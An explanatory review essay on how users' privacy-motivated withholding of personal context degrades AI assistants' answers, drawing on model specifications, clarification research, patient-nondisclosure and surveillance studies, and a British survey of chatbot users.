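# How privacy-driven withholding of context undermines specifying user intent to AI

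## How assistants infer intent, and what withheld context does to it

Many people now take questions about illness, money, law and family trouble to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The quality of the answers depends partly on what they type. A painkiller that is safe for most adults can be unsafe for someone on blood thinners, and the assistant cannot check which drugs a person takes. Some users leave such facts out on purpose because they do not know who will read the chat, how long the company will keep it, or what someone might later do with it.

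*Context* means the facts about a user's situation, constraints and purposes that affect what a good answer would be. *Intent* is what the user wants to achieve, including goals and limits that the request does not state. *Withholding* means deliberately leaving context out, blurring it, falsifying it, or avoiding the question. It is *privacy-driven* when the user does it because of who might see, keep or use the information. A request is *underspecified* when it lacks information needed to answer it well for this user, whatever the cause.

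Three claims need separate evidence: that people withhold information, that they do so for privacy, and that they get worse answers as a result. A user may withhold a fact for reasons unrelated to privacy, and that fact might not have changed the answer.

### From a request to a guess

The user's latest message is often a small part of what the model receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the input as a list of messages. These include messages from OpenAI, the developer whose app the person is using, and the user, as well as the assistant's own earlier replies and the results of tools such as web search. A product with a memory feature also adds notes from past chats. The model writes its reply from all this, one word or piece of a word at a time, and doesn't have to write down what the user wants first. Its guess about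 intent shows in the reply itself, though models that reason before answering often state it in their reasoning.

Assistants infer intent first from the user's words, but OpenAI tells its models to look beyond them. Its example of a misread request is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." Sometimes users give no instruction, as when they paste in an error message and expect an explanation.

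Earlier conversation helps an assistant infer what the user wants. When it is unclear whether the user is following up or changing the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards treating the earlier material as still relevant. But when a chat grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT drops part of the history, possibly without the user knowing. The model can then lack a fact the user shared earlier, even if the user never withheld it.

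Stored memory works the same way across chats. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the roster of "the giants", a name that two American teams and a Japanese one share. If memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco baseball team, the assistant should simply give that team's roster. Without that memory, OpenAI counts the same answer as a violation because the model would be guessing.

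A model uses its training to fill in what the user's words, the conversation history and saved memory leave out. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, for example, it should list the ones in New York State and offer to switch if they meant another Rochester. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", partly to avoid asking them trivial questions. That instruction does not cover users' circumstances, such as whether they are ill or about to lose their income, but a model has to make assumptions about those too, and the natural assumption is whatever is usual among people who write similar messages. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's defaults the assistant's "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference, and concedes that the assistant "rarely knows the user's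 full situation".

Developers now expect assistants to infer more about intent than they used to. OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, writing that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can judge well when instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has a subsection called "consider context carefully", which explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should shape the model's view of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 examples are probably still a fair guide.

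Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes a person's immediate request from the aim behind it and from the standards the person takes for granted. Someone who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. Anthropic also warns against assuming wishes that the evidence does not support.

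Both companies describe how they intend their assistants to behave, and OpenAI states that its released models do not yet fully match its document. The intended behavior still matters for withheld context, because an assistant that tries to serve the aim behind a request depends more on the facts of the case than one that answers the literal question. It can give someone the current interest rate on a five-year account without knowing anything about her, but it needs to know a good deal to advise whether she should open one.

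### What gaps cost when nobody is hiding anything

Ordinary requests often leave out information that an assistant needs. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 653 questions with pictures that people had posted on Korean online forums, and paired each with a rewritten version that stated the missing information. In a typical original, someone posts a picture of a ceiling fixture and asks how to remove "this". GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 48.0% on the originals and 57.6% on the rewrites. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano went from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web helped less than rewriting the question did, presumably because a search only helps once it is clear what to look for.

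None of those forum users had any evident privacy motive, which makes the result a useful baseline, since missing context does the same harm whatever the reason it is missing. The size of the effect is less certain. The rewriting put into words what the picture already showed, so part of the gain may come from the model no longer having to interpret the picture. The researchers had also excluded questions that older models found easy. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, though no model can extract a fact that is in neither the text nor the picture.

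When context is missing, an assistant that assumes the typical case is right often enough to hide the problem. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines MediQ, a medical test in which the model starts with only part of the patient's information. A mid-sized model got roughly 60 to 70% of the cases right from that information alone. It didn't need the missing facts because the answer for a typical patient was usually correct. In the remaining cases, a confident wrong answer would have looked the same as a correct one.

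Huang and colleagues therefore built groups of problems that share the same opening facts but differ in the hidden answer, so that a model can't succeed by assuming the usual case. The models they tested detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic puzzles that lacked two facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They solved the puzzles when given all the missing facts, so reasoning was not the obstacle. The amount of missing information is, if anything, harder to estimate in a conversation about someone's life, which, unlike a puzzle, has no fixed list of things to ask about.

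### Why a fact goes missing

Suppose a user asks whether to lock her savings into a five-year account and does not mention that her job is ending. The chat log looks the same whatever her reason for leaving this out, but what would lead her to mention it depends a good deal on that reason.

| Reason | What is going on | What might bring the fact out |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | She is comparing interest rates and her job is not on her mind | Almost any reminder |
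| Thinking it irrelevant | She takes the question to be about rates | An explanation of why income matters to a five-year lock |
| Effort | The story of the redundancy is long and she is on her phone | A question she can answer in one word |
| Embarrassment | She has not told anyone and does not want to type it | Tact, or a way to answer without the story |
| Doubt about the machine | She expects a stock reply whatever she adds | Seeing the answer change when she adds something |
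| Fear about data | She wonders whether a lender or a future employer could see the chat | Believable limits on who sees it and who keeps it |

The right-hand column is based on reasoning, not measurement, and real people mix these motives. Fear about data is privacy-driven by definition. Embarrassment is privacy-driven if she dreads a human reviewer reading the chat, but not if she would find the sentence just as hard to write in a diary no one else would ever see. The distinction matters in practice because stronger data protection does not help a user who forgot to give context, and a user who is afraid may not answer even a well-placed question. Researchers can tell the motives apart only by asking people, as a survey of 211 people in Britain did, or by varying the privacy terms and measuring whether disclosure changes.

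In privacy research, the *privacy calculus* is the theory that people weigh the expected benefit of disclosing something against the expected harm, and disclose when the benefit looks larger. A change in either could therefore lead someone to share what they had withheld. The theory also assumes that people can estimate both, which is hard with an AI assistant because users seldom know which facts would change the answer or what happens to the chat.

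The *privacy paradox* is the observation that people say they are concerned about privacy but do little to protect it. Some researchers take this as proof that the concern is shallow. Others respond that a general worry differs from a particular decision, and that someone may worry sincerely but see no practical way to act on it. Either way, a survey in which users say they are anxious about their chats does not establish that they change what they type.

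Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed *contextual integrity*, the theory that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A woman who tells her bank's adviser that she is losing her job has a fair idea of those terms. If she types the same sentence to a chatbot, it goes to a software company, and people have had little time to settle what that company may do with it. She can therefore be willing to tell the adviser but not the chatbot without being inconsistent.

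### What one fact is worth

The savings question is simple enough to put numbers on. All of them are illustrative, in arbitrary units of benefit to the user.

| Advice | Her job is safe | Her job ends |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the savings for five years | +10 | −60 |
| Keep cash | 0 | 0 |

The lock pays a little extra interest if all goes well. If her income stops, she has to borrow at a high rate or pay a penalty to withdraw her own money, which is why the figure is −60.

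Suppose the assistant knows nothing about her job and assumes by default that one in ten users in her position is about to lose theirs. The expected value of locking is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = +3, against 0 for cash, so the assistant recommends locking. The recommendation is correct given what the assistant knows, but this user is about to lose her job, so she would lose 60. The advice changes only when the chance of job loss exceeds one in seven, about 14%, where the expected gain and loss cancel out.

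Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking for a missing fact as the best outcome the assistant can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the best it can expect now. In symbols, with *U* for the user's benefit and *y* for the advice:

value of asking = E[ max over *y* of E(*U* | answer) ] − max over *y* of E(*U*)

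If users answer truthfully, the assistant tells nine in ten to "lock", which gains them 10 each, and tells the tenth to "keep cash", which yields 0, for an average of 9. Without the answer the average is 3, so asking adds 6.

Disclosure is worth 60 to the woman herself, ten times the average benefit of 6. An assistant that weighs the bother of a question against that average may reasonably not ask. She knows about the job and would gain 60 by mentioning it, but she doesn't know how much she would gain. She can see the risk of telling the assistant but not the advice she would have received, so her privacy calculus may lead her to keep quiet when she would have chosen to speak up had she known what she was giving up.

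The formula also assumes that the user will answer, and answer truthfully. Pranav M R and colleagues trained their assistant on image requests, using simulated users who have the full description of the picture and reply to the assistant's questions, though some run out of patience. These simulated users are a fair model of someone who forgot a detail or didn't bother to type it, but a frightened user may dodge the question or lie. If she says her job is secure and the assistant accepts this, its estimate of the chance of job loss drops to nearly nothing, and the assistant recommends the lock with more confidence than if she had said nothing.

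The advice depends on whether she may need the money soon, and she can simply say, "I might have to draw on this within a year." That sentence mentions neither her employer nor a redundancy, yet it is enough to raise the estimate past 14%. Much of what people withhold may be similar, in that the advice depends on a fairly bland constraint rather than the private fact behind it. But people can only see this if they understand something about how the advice depends on the facts, and those who ask for advice often lack that understanding.

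### When silence counts as evidence

So far the assistant has treated a missing fact as no information. It could do better if people with something to hide are more likely to keep quiet. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are losing their jobs and 80% of them hide it, while 20% of the other 900 also say nothing about work. That makes 80 + 180 = 260 silent users, of whom about 31% are about to lose their income. For a silent user, the lock now has an expected value of about −11.5, so keeping cash is the better advice.

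The totals for all 1,000 users show where the gains and losses fall:

| How the assistant treats silent users | Safe, say so (720) | Safe, silent (180) | Losing job, silent (80) | Losing job, say so (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the silence, advises the lock | +7,200 | +1,800 | −4,800 | 0 | +4,200 |
| Takes silence as a warning, advises cash | +7,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +7,200 |
| For comparison: everyone discloses | +7,200 | +1,800 | 0 | 0 | +9,000 |

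When the assistant ignores silence, the group loses 4,800 to withholding, all of it borne by the people who hid a job loss. When the assistant treats silence as a warning, the total drops to 1,800 and falls instead on the 180 people with safe jobs who did not mention work. Each of them loses 10 because other people are hiding something. The smaller total makes this trade easy to defend, but it still harms people who did nothing except leave out a fact about themselves, and they are unlikely ever to learn of it.

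The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. People with secure jobs rarely mention that when they ask about savings. If 90% of safe users say nothing about work, the silent group contains 810 of them alongside the 80, the chance of job loss is 9%, and the lock is again the better advice. With these payoffs, the inference works only if fewer than about 53% of safe users are silent. The forum questions that Choi and colleagues gathered suggest that people normally leave things out, so silence in an unprompted chat is probably weak evidence. It is much stronger evidence if the assistant has asked about her job and she has changed the subject.

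Users can also respond to being second-guessed. Those with safe jobs have a reason to say so, to avoid the cautious advice, and as they leave the silent group, those who remain look more and more suspect. Economists call this *unraveling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked it out in 1981 for sellers who can prove the quality of what they sell. Chat users can prove very little, which weakens the effect, but it is still a concern for anyone who values the option of saying nothing.

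The inference itself may also feel like an intrusion. The woman with the failing job decided not to tell a software company about it. If the assistant replies that she should keep cash in case she is about to be out of work, it has put her secret on the screen and perhaps in the stored record she was worried about. In Nissenbaum's terms, the information has reached a recipient she never sent it to. It would be gentler for the assistant to adjust its advice without saying why, but then users could not correct a wrong guess, including the 180 about whom this one is wrong.

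## What earlier research found about why people disclose or hold back

Long before chatbots, people withheld information from doctors, interviewers and search engines, and researchers have spent decades studying why. Some asked people for their reasons. Others compared what people did before and after news of surveillance, or randomly assigned them to different privacy terms and measured how much they disclosed. Random assignment gives the best evidence that the terms themselves affected what people disclosed. The main studies did not measure whether people who withheld information got worse help as a result.

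### What patients keep from clinicians

Most Americans who answer online surveys have at some point hidden something medically relevant from a clinician. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 4,510 adults, which listed seven things a patient might avoid mentioning. Among the 2,011 respondents who were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, the average age was 36 and 81.1% had avoided mentioning at least one of the seven. Among the other 2,499, who belonged to a web panel and were 50 or older, 61.4% had done so.

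People most often hid that they disagreed with the clinician's advice (45.7% and 31.4%) or had not understood the instructions (31.8% and 24.3%). Fewer (15.5% and 10.4%) had deliberately not mentioned a drug they were taking, which is the sort of fact an assistant would need. Anyone who had hidden something then ticked every reason that applied.

| Reason for not telling the clinician | Younger sample | Older sample |
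|---|---|---|
| Not wanting judgment or a lecture | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| Not wanting to hear how bad the behavior is | 75.7% | 61.1% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% |
| Not wanting to take up more time | 45.2% | 35.9% |
| Thinking it did not matter | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Not wanting it in the medical record | 34.5% | 30.6% |
| Not wanting the clinician to tell family | 12.7% | 13.3% |

The figures are shares of the withheld items, and they show that patients cited fear of judgment more than twice as often as fear of the record. The comparison is a little rough, because the survey did not offer the judgment option for disagreement or misunderstanding, the two things patients most often withheld. But the gap is wide, and the record option probably overstates concern about data privacy itself. Some patients may want a fact kept out of the record because an insurer could see it, but others may fear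 that the next doctor will read it and judge them. More secure records would not help patients who don't want the doctor they are seeing to know.

People also gave these reasons afterwards, and may have been rationalizing a decision they never thought through. Those in worse health were slightly more likely to have withheld something, even though they had more to lose by doing so. In a second analysis of the same surveys, *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) found that at least a quarter of those who had faced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault had hidden it from their clinician. The main reasons again included embarrassment and fear of judgment, along with fear of a difficult follow-up. This last fear is sometimes justified, because clinician confidentiality has legal exceptions such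 as duty-to-warn laws.

The best-known figure on withholding information because of fears about data comes from a national US health survey. *Concern about Security and Privacy* (Agaku and colleagues, 2014) used responses from 3,959 people, collected between October 2011 and February 2012 with a response rate of 36.7%. About 12.3% said they had kept something from a clinician because they worried about the privacy or security of their records. A later review, *Understanding the Barriers and Facilitators to Sharing Patient-Generated Health Data*, adds that the odds of withholding were higher among people who worried about faxed or electronic transfer, or who felt they had little say over how others used their data.

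Even this stated fear about data seems to depend heavily on how people get on with their clinician. *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy* used the same survey round and adjusted for other characteristics. It found that the predicted chance of withholding over privacy was 23.9% for people who rated their care as fair or poor and 8.4% for those who rated it excellent. Whether the clinician used electronic records made no detectable difference. The causation could run the other way, since a patient who hides things may well get poorer care, but a fear mainly about computers doesn't easily explain the pattern.

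The 12.3% may also be out of date. *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns* found that the share of American women who withheld information because they worried about the security of their records fell from 13.4% in 2011 to 8.3% in 2018. It also found that women who communicated better with their clinicians withheld less. According to Fierce Healthcare, researchers who compared the 2011 and 2014 rounds found that privacy concerns had no greater effect on withholding in 2014 than in 2011, although breaches of health data had become more common.

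### What people stopped looking up after June 2013

A *chilling effect* occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or inquiry because they fear that someone is watching or will punish them. It is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't do. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked about the agency's mass surveillance of the internet. Because the news broke suddenly, researchers could compare people's behavior before and after it.

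Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Penney then fitted this model:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

Here "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. β₁ measures the trend before the disclosures, β₂ any sudden jump or fall, and β₃ any change in the trend afterwards. The estimated fall was over 30% of the views in May 2013. Without the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two outbreaks of fighting in Gaza, the fall was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views each month to a loss of about 26,000.

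Traffic can fall for many reasons, so Penney also looked at articles that should not have worried anyone.

| Articles | Estimated fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| The 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney treats the security articles as unaffected because their 19% fall was not statistically significant. But a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not establish that the groups differ. Correcting for the similarity between consecutive months' traffic widened the gap, with falls of 25% for the terrorism articles and 7% for the security articles. Depending on the comparison, surveillance might explain anywhere from 7 to 24 percentage points of the fall. The Boston Marathon bombing in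 April 2013 probably makes the estimate less reliable still, because it would have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, and some of June's fall may have been a return to normal.

Google searches showed a smaller change. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries and had independent raters score how sensitive each term was. By Penney's account, they estimated that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5%. Headlines announced that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, the searches recovered after a few months, whereas the Wikipedia articles Penney studied were still losing readers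 more than a year later.

The searches people avoided seem to have depended on who they thought was watching. According to Priceonomics' account of the search study, users abroad cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as those about escorts or gender reassignment, but Americans did not. An American who feared the security services had a reason to avoid searching for "dirty bomb" but little reason to avoid an embarrassing medical term.

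Penney argues that the results count against the privacy paradox because people's concern showed in their behavior. The results also fit a 2015 Pew poll in which 13% of Americans who had heard of the disclosures said they had avoided certain terms online, according to a news report that Strategic Study India (2016) republished. However, neither traffic study could follow individuals, so readers who stopped opening an article may have read the same material elsewhere. The 415 people who rated Penney's topics also put their likelihood of avoiding them under government monitoring at an average of only 2.62 out of 5.

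The Hamas article that Penney set aside normally drew about 72,000 views a month, but in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, it drew 1.2 million. Penney suggests that readers' wish to understand the war outweighed any worry about monitoring, as the privacy calculus would predict, or that the fighting brought in new readers who had never worried much about being watched.

### Whether promises help

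People who hold back because they fear who will see what they say may disclose more if they are promised that few people will see it. Survey researchers call this promise a *confidentiality assurance* and have tested it extensively. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality Assurances and Response*, pooled the experiments and found that stronger assurances generally did not improve response. When the questions were sensitive, however, stronger assurances produced a small but statistically significant improvement, which held up under a range of statistical controls.

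The wording of a confidentiality assurance can have little effect. Dillman, Singer and Clark sent forms with the 1990 US census questions to a sample of 30,000 households, with one of two confidentiality assurances displayed prominently on each form. The choice of assurance had no significant effect on how many households replied, whereas stressing that a reply was mandatory raised the number. This result doesn't show how a form with no assurance would have done. In an interview study on sensitive topics, Singer found that few people refused any question. On the questions refused most often, which were all about behavior, people promised absolute confidentiality refused less often. Asking for a signature before the interview seemed to make people more guarded, and the data were better when people signed afterwards.

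Confidentiality assurances can also backfire. Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992) found that elaborate ones made people less willing to take part in a survey. A long assurance suggests that the questions will be risky to answer. It may comfort people who were already worried, but it gives those who had not thought about privacy a reason to do so. That would explain why assurances help with sensitive questions and do little for others.

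In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed *randomized response*, a survey method that doesn't require people to trust the researcher. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 people have driven drunk. Each person spins a pointer that nobody else can see. It has a 70% chance of landing on "I have driven drunk" and a 30% chance of landing on "I have never driven drunk", and the person answers only yes or no to whether the statement is true. If the share of people who have driven drunk is π, the expected share of yes answers is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π). When 380 people answer yes, 0.38 = 0.3 + 0.4π, so the estimate of π is 20%. Yet the chance that any one person who answered yes has driven drunk is only 37%.

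An assistant needs to know the fact about the individual user, which Warner's pointer hides. In the savings example, honest answers would raise the average benefit per user from 3 to 9, but answers given through the pointer would raise it only to 4.5. With the pointer, the assistant would still tell three in ten of the users about to lose their jobs to lock up their money. Adding more noise to the answers would protect users better but make the advice worse.

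### Control, and cues that mislead

Companies often give users privacy settings instead of promises about how their data will be used, on the theory that people who control their data can protect their own privacy. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), in *Misplaced Confidences*, ran three experiments with students that cast doubt on this theory. In one, they invited 132 students to answer 40 questions for profiles on a planned campus networking site. They told one group that the site would publish all of their profiles, and the other that it would publish a random half. Students in the second group were half as likely to have their profiles published, yet they answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

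Brandimarte and colleagues interpret the lottery as a loss of control, and think people react to that loss more than to the actual risk. Students may instead have seen less point in filling in a profile that might never appear, but the two groups wrote about equally long answers to open questions, and the gap between them was widest on intrusive questions, which suggests caution more than laziness. The lottery may also have put students off simply because it seemed odd.

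The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who could see the site. Under the lottery, students answered clearly fewer intrusive questions if faculty as well as students would have access. When publication was certain, adding faculty made much less difference. In the third, 134 students answered ten questions about behavior such as stealing and drug use, for possible publication in a research bulletin. Some gave permission to publish just by answering. Others had to tick either a single box for everything or a box for each question. Students with boxes released more answers, and those with a box for each question released the most. Every student with a single box ticked it. When the researchers also asked to publish students' gender, age and country of birth, which makes it far easier to identify someone, everyone in that group agreed.

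People who feel in control of releasing information may take more risk with it, an effect called the *control paradox*. Brandimarte and colleagues distinguish control over whether to release information from control over who can access it and how they use it. The harm comes from access and use, but people are deciding about release, and a tick box keeps their attention on that decision. Their three experiments all used students at one university and modest stakes, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

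The look of a website can also mislead people. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) reports four experiments in which people's willingness to admit to sensitive things depended on cues that had little to do with the real risk and were sometimes misleading. People revealed more to a survey that looked casual and unprofessional, though an amateurish site is, if anything, more likely to misuse what it collects. The effect weakened when the researchers first got people thinking about privacy, for instance by having them pick out phishing emails. This fits the trouble with elaborate assurances, since a formal privacy statement also gets people thinking about privacy.

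### Telling a machine

If patients withhold information mostly because they fear a clinician's judgment, they should disclose more to a computer. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared answers to personal questions given on a computer with answers given in an interview or on paper. People disclosed more to the computer, by 0.33 standard deviations on average, or 0.21 once the researchers removed six outlying studies. The gap was 0.62 against face-to-face interviews but only 0.20 against paper forms. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person at a computer discloses more than about 73% of people in interviews and about 58% of people filling in paper forms. Much of the computer's advantage therefore came from the absence of an interviewer, which paper forms also provide.

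The advantage was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16). It also shrank over time, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to significantly less in those from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler wondered whether this was because people had learned what computers can do with their answers, but the effect was no smaller for students, who presumably knew computers better, than for other adults. In an experiment they describe, people revealed less to a "counselor" shown as a talking face on a screen than to the same counselor in plain text.

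In 2014 a team at the University of Southern California tested whether disclosure depends on actually talking to a machine or only on believing so. The researchers brought 239 adults to a laboratory for a simulated medical intake interview with an animated character, according to Hatmaker, in *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*. They told half the participants that software ran the character and the other half that a person did. In each group, software actually ran the character for some participants and a hidden operator ran it for others. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It’s Only a Computer*, found that people who believed they were talking to software felt less resistance to disclosing and tried less hard to look good. Who actually ran the character affected only how usable people found it. The researchers attributed the effect to "the sense that no one is observing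 or judging", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*.

### What this predicts for chatbots

Two fears reported in the clinic studies predict opposite behavior with chatbots. Most patients who hid something feared the clinician's judgment, so they should tell a chatbot more than they tell a doctor. A smaller group worried about the information being recorded. They should tell a chatbot less, because everything they type is recorded and held by a company without a doctor's duty of secrecy. The same person can have both fears, and may type freely about drinking that shames her but leave out a job loss that a lender could use against her. Fear of judgment was much more common in clinics, so on balance people should tell chatbots more. Some other explanation is needed for why people in one experiment wrote less to a chatbot than to a doctor.

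Users' beliefs about who can read their chats should affect what they disclose more than who can actually read them. If a news story reports that employees read some chats, users should start to hold back as they would with a person, even if the software hasn't changed. A user who wrongly thinks that nobody can look will say too much. The surveillance studies suggest that people would avoid only the subjects that the feared reader cares about. Their results differ on how long this would last, since Google searches recovered within months but traffic to the Wikipedia articles did not.

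The effect of a warm, humanlike manner is less clear. Patients who communicate well with their clinicians withhold less, which suggests that people would disclose more to an assistant that seems to know and like them. But people disclosed less to a talking face than to plain text, which suggests that an assistant should seem more like a form. An experiment could test this by varying the assistant's manner while keeping the privacy terms the same, preferably with questions that people find embarrassing.

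Privacy notices should help a little when they appear beside a question that already worries the user, such as one about drugs or debts, but may do harm if they appear on every screen. Privacy settings are likely to get people to disclose more than notices do, which calls for caution. Brandimarte and colleagues' results suggest that a delete button could make users more forthcoming even if the company went on using their chats as before. A rise in disclosure after a new privacy feature therefore isn't evidence that the feature protects anyone. To find out whether it does, one has to check who can still see the chats and what they may do with them.

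The spike in readers of the Hamas article suggests that people who urgently need to know something will mostly ask. Someone with chest pain will probably type whatever might help, but a person choosing a savings account doesn't feel that urgency and is more likely to leave out an awkward fact, even if the advice depends heavily on it.

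## What chatbot users hold back: a survey of 211 people in Britain

Surveys of chatbot users can partly test these predictions. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), came closest to asking people directly what they keep from a chatbot. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in academic studies, and accepted UK adults who used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a month. They left privacy out of the study's title, description and screening questions to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. After discarding ten responses that failed quality checks, they had 211. Nearly everyone had used ChatGPT, and about 70% had a university degree.

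### What people would share

The researchers showed people mock-up screens of a fictional chatbot, ConvoGenie, and asked how willing they would be to share twelve types of information with it, from 1 ("not at all willing") to 5 ("very willing"). They told people to assume each type was relevant to the task. In an early trial without that instruction, many had struggled to answer because they couldn't picture why a chatbot would need the information. The instruction also removes irrelevance as a reason for leaving a fact out.

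| Type of information | Not at all willing | Quite or very willing |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and interests | 5.7% | 58.3% |
| General demographics | 9.5% | 42.2% |
| Sexual orientation | 14.2% | 46.4% |
| Religion or political affiliation | 16.6% | 40.7% |
| Health and medical history | 20.9% | 27.5% |
| Budget and purchases | 28.4% | 21.4% |
| Personal life and relationships | 32.7% | 16.1% |
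| Work content | 47.9% | 18.0% |
| Credit score | 50.7% | 9.9% |
| Contact details, including name | 65.9% | 4.2% |
| Personal photos | 69.7% | 3.8% |
| Banking details | 93.4% | 0% |

Good advice usually doesn't depend on the details that people guard most. A card number, for example, doesn't improve advice about a savings account. Health, budgets and personal life affect the quality of an answer far more, yet between a fifth and a third of respondents would share nothing about these topics even when it was relevant. Another 31.7% were only "slightly willing" to share health information, and they might mention a symptom but leave out the diagnosis.

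### What people had done

On average, people had taken 1.4 of the eight protective steps on the researchers' list. The most common was deleting chat history (31.3%), followed by removing sensitive information from prompts (27.0%). Only 15 people (7.1%) had opted out of letting the company train its models on their chats. Most of the 61 who knew about that option had not used it, though the paper gives their share as three-quarters and their number as 41, which is two-thirds.

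The 27.0% is a poor measure of how many people withhold context. The box was labelled "Removed personal information from prompts", so it covers someone who once deleted a phone number from a CV, which would not have made the response worse. It misses someone who never asks about their health and so has nothing to remove. When the researchers asked an open question about what would help people protect their privacy, 67 described their own strategies, mostly ways of limiting what they disclose. Some avoided sensitive uses. Others used *redaction*, replacing a detail such as a name with a placeholder, or *abstraction*, replacing it with something more general, such as "a large US city" for New York.

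Only six people reported that removing details from prompts made the output less relevant. They were 4% of the 151 people who gave a usable answer to either open question. If all six were among the 57 who had removed details from prompts, about one in ten of that group noticed less relevant output. One of the six worked hard not to share personal information but wrote, "I feel the responses I get back are too generic." Vague wording also failed on tasks such as drafting emails, which needed more specific information.

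The researchers asked open questions about what made privacy hard to protect and what would help, but never about the quality of answers. The six brought it up unprompted, and asking directly would probably have turned up more such comments. Even then, users can report only the losses they notice, and a confident wrong answer is harder to spot than a bland one. They may also wrongly blame withholding for a generic answer, since chatbots sometimes give those to people who have told them everything. The six comments show that some users feel protecting their privacy gets them worse answers, but not how much worse.

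### Feeling safe, or holding back, for the wrong reasons

Many of the 211 respondents misunderstood the settings meant to protect them. Malki and colleagues showed them a settings page and asked what would happen if they switched off "Chat history and training". Just over half (54.0%) correctly expected the company to stop training on their future chats while the model kept what it had already learned. Another 36.0% thought the model would also lose what it had learned from them, and 10.0% thought the company would keep training on their chats anyway.

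People trusted deletion even more. After pressing "Delete all chats", 76.4% expected the company to erase their history immediately and permanently, and another 11.8% expected this within days. According to the researchers, OpenAI normally kept deleted chats for 30 days. About 43% also expected anything the model had learned from their chats to be removed within days. In practice, that would require retraining the model from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for each request.

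These mistakes could affect what people type. Someone who believes that deletion is instant may feel safe describing an illness in full, and so get a good answer. Correcting that belief might make them say less next time and get worse advice. If the 10% who think that opting out does nothing keep quiet to avoid training, they get worse answers when they could have opted out instead. The researchers did not test whether people's beliefs predicted what they would share, so it is unknown how often either happens.

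Fear of training probably explains little of the withholding, since 73.9% of people were at most slightly concerned about it. Commercial profiling bothered them much more. About 59% were quite or very concerned by a scenario in which a user asks a chatbot for budgeting advice and credit agencies then buy predictions about that user's finances. But only 19.9% had thought of anything like this before the survey, so this fear can't explain what the other four in five had left out of earlier chats. By contrast, about half had already thought about hackers leaking chats from a company's database, and 63.0% found that quite or very concerning.

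### Who removes details

People aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to have removed sensitive information from prompts. The odds were about a fifth as high for people under 25, and about a third as high for those aged 35 to 54. The odds were about 2.4 times as high for people who used chatbots for work as for those who didn't, and 2.5 times as high for people who used more than one chatbot. These ratios are rough because only 57 people had removed anything and only 24 people were under 25.

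Removing details from prompts looks more like a habit of practiced office users than a sign of fear. Someone who removes a client's name from a report may be following an employer's rule without worrying about their own privacy. People who used chatbots for health and personal advice, who had the most private information at stake, were not detectably more likely to remove details. Women were less willing than men to share several types of information, including their budgets, but about equally likely to have edited a prompt. They may never have typed that information at all.

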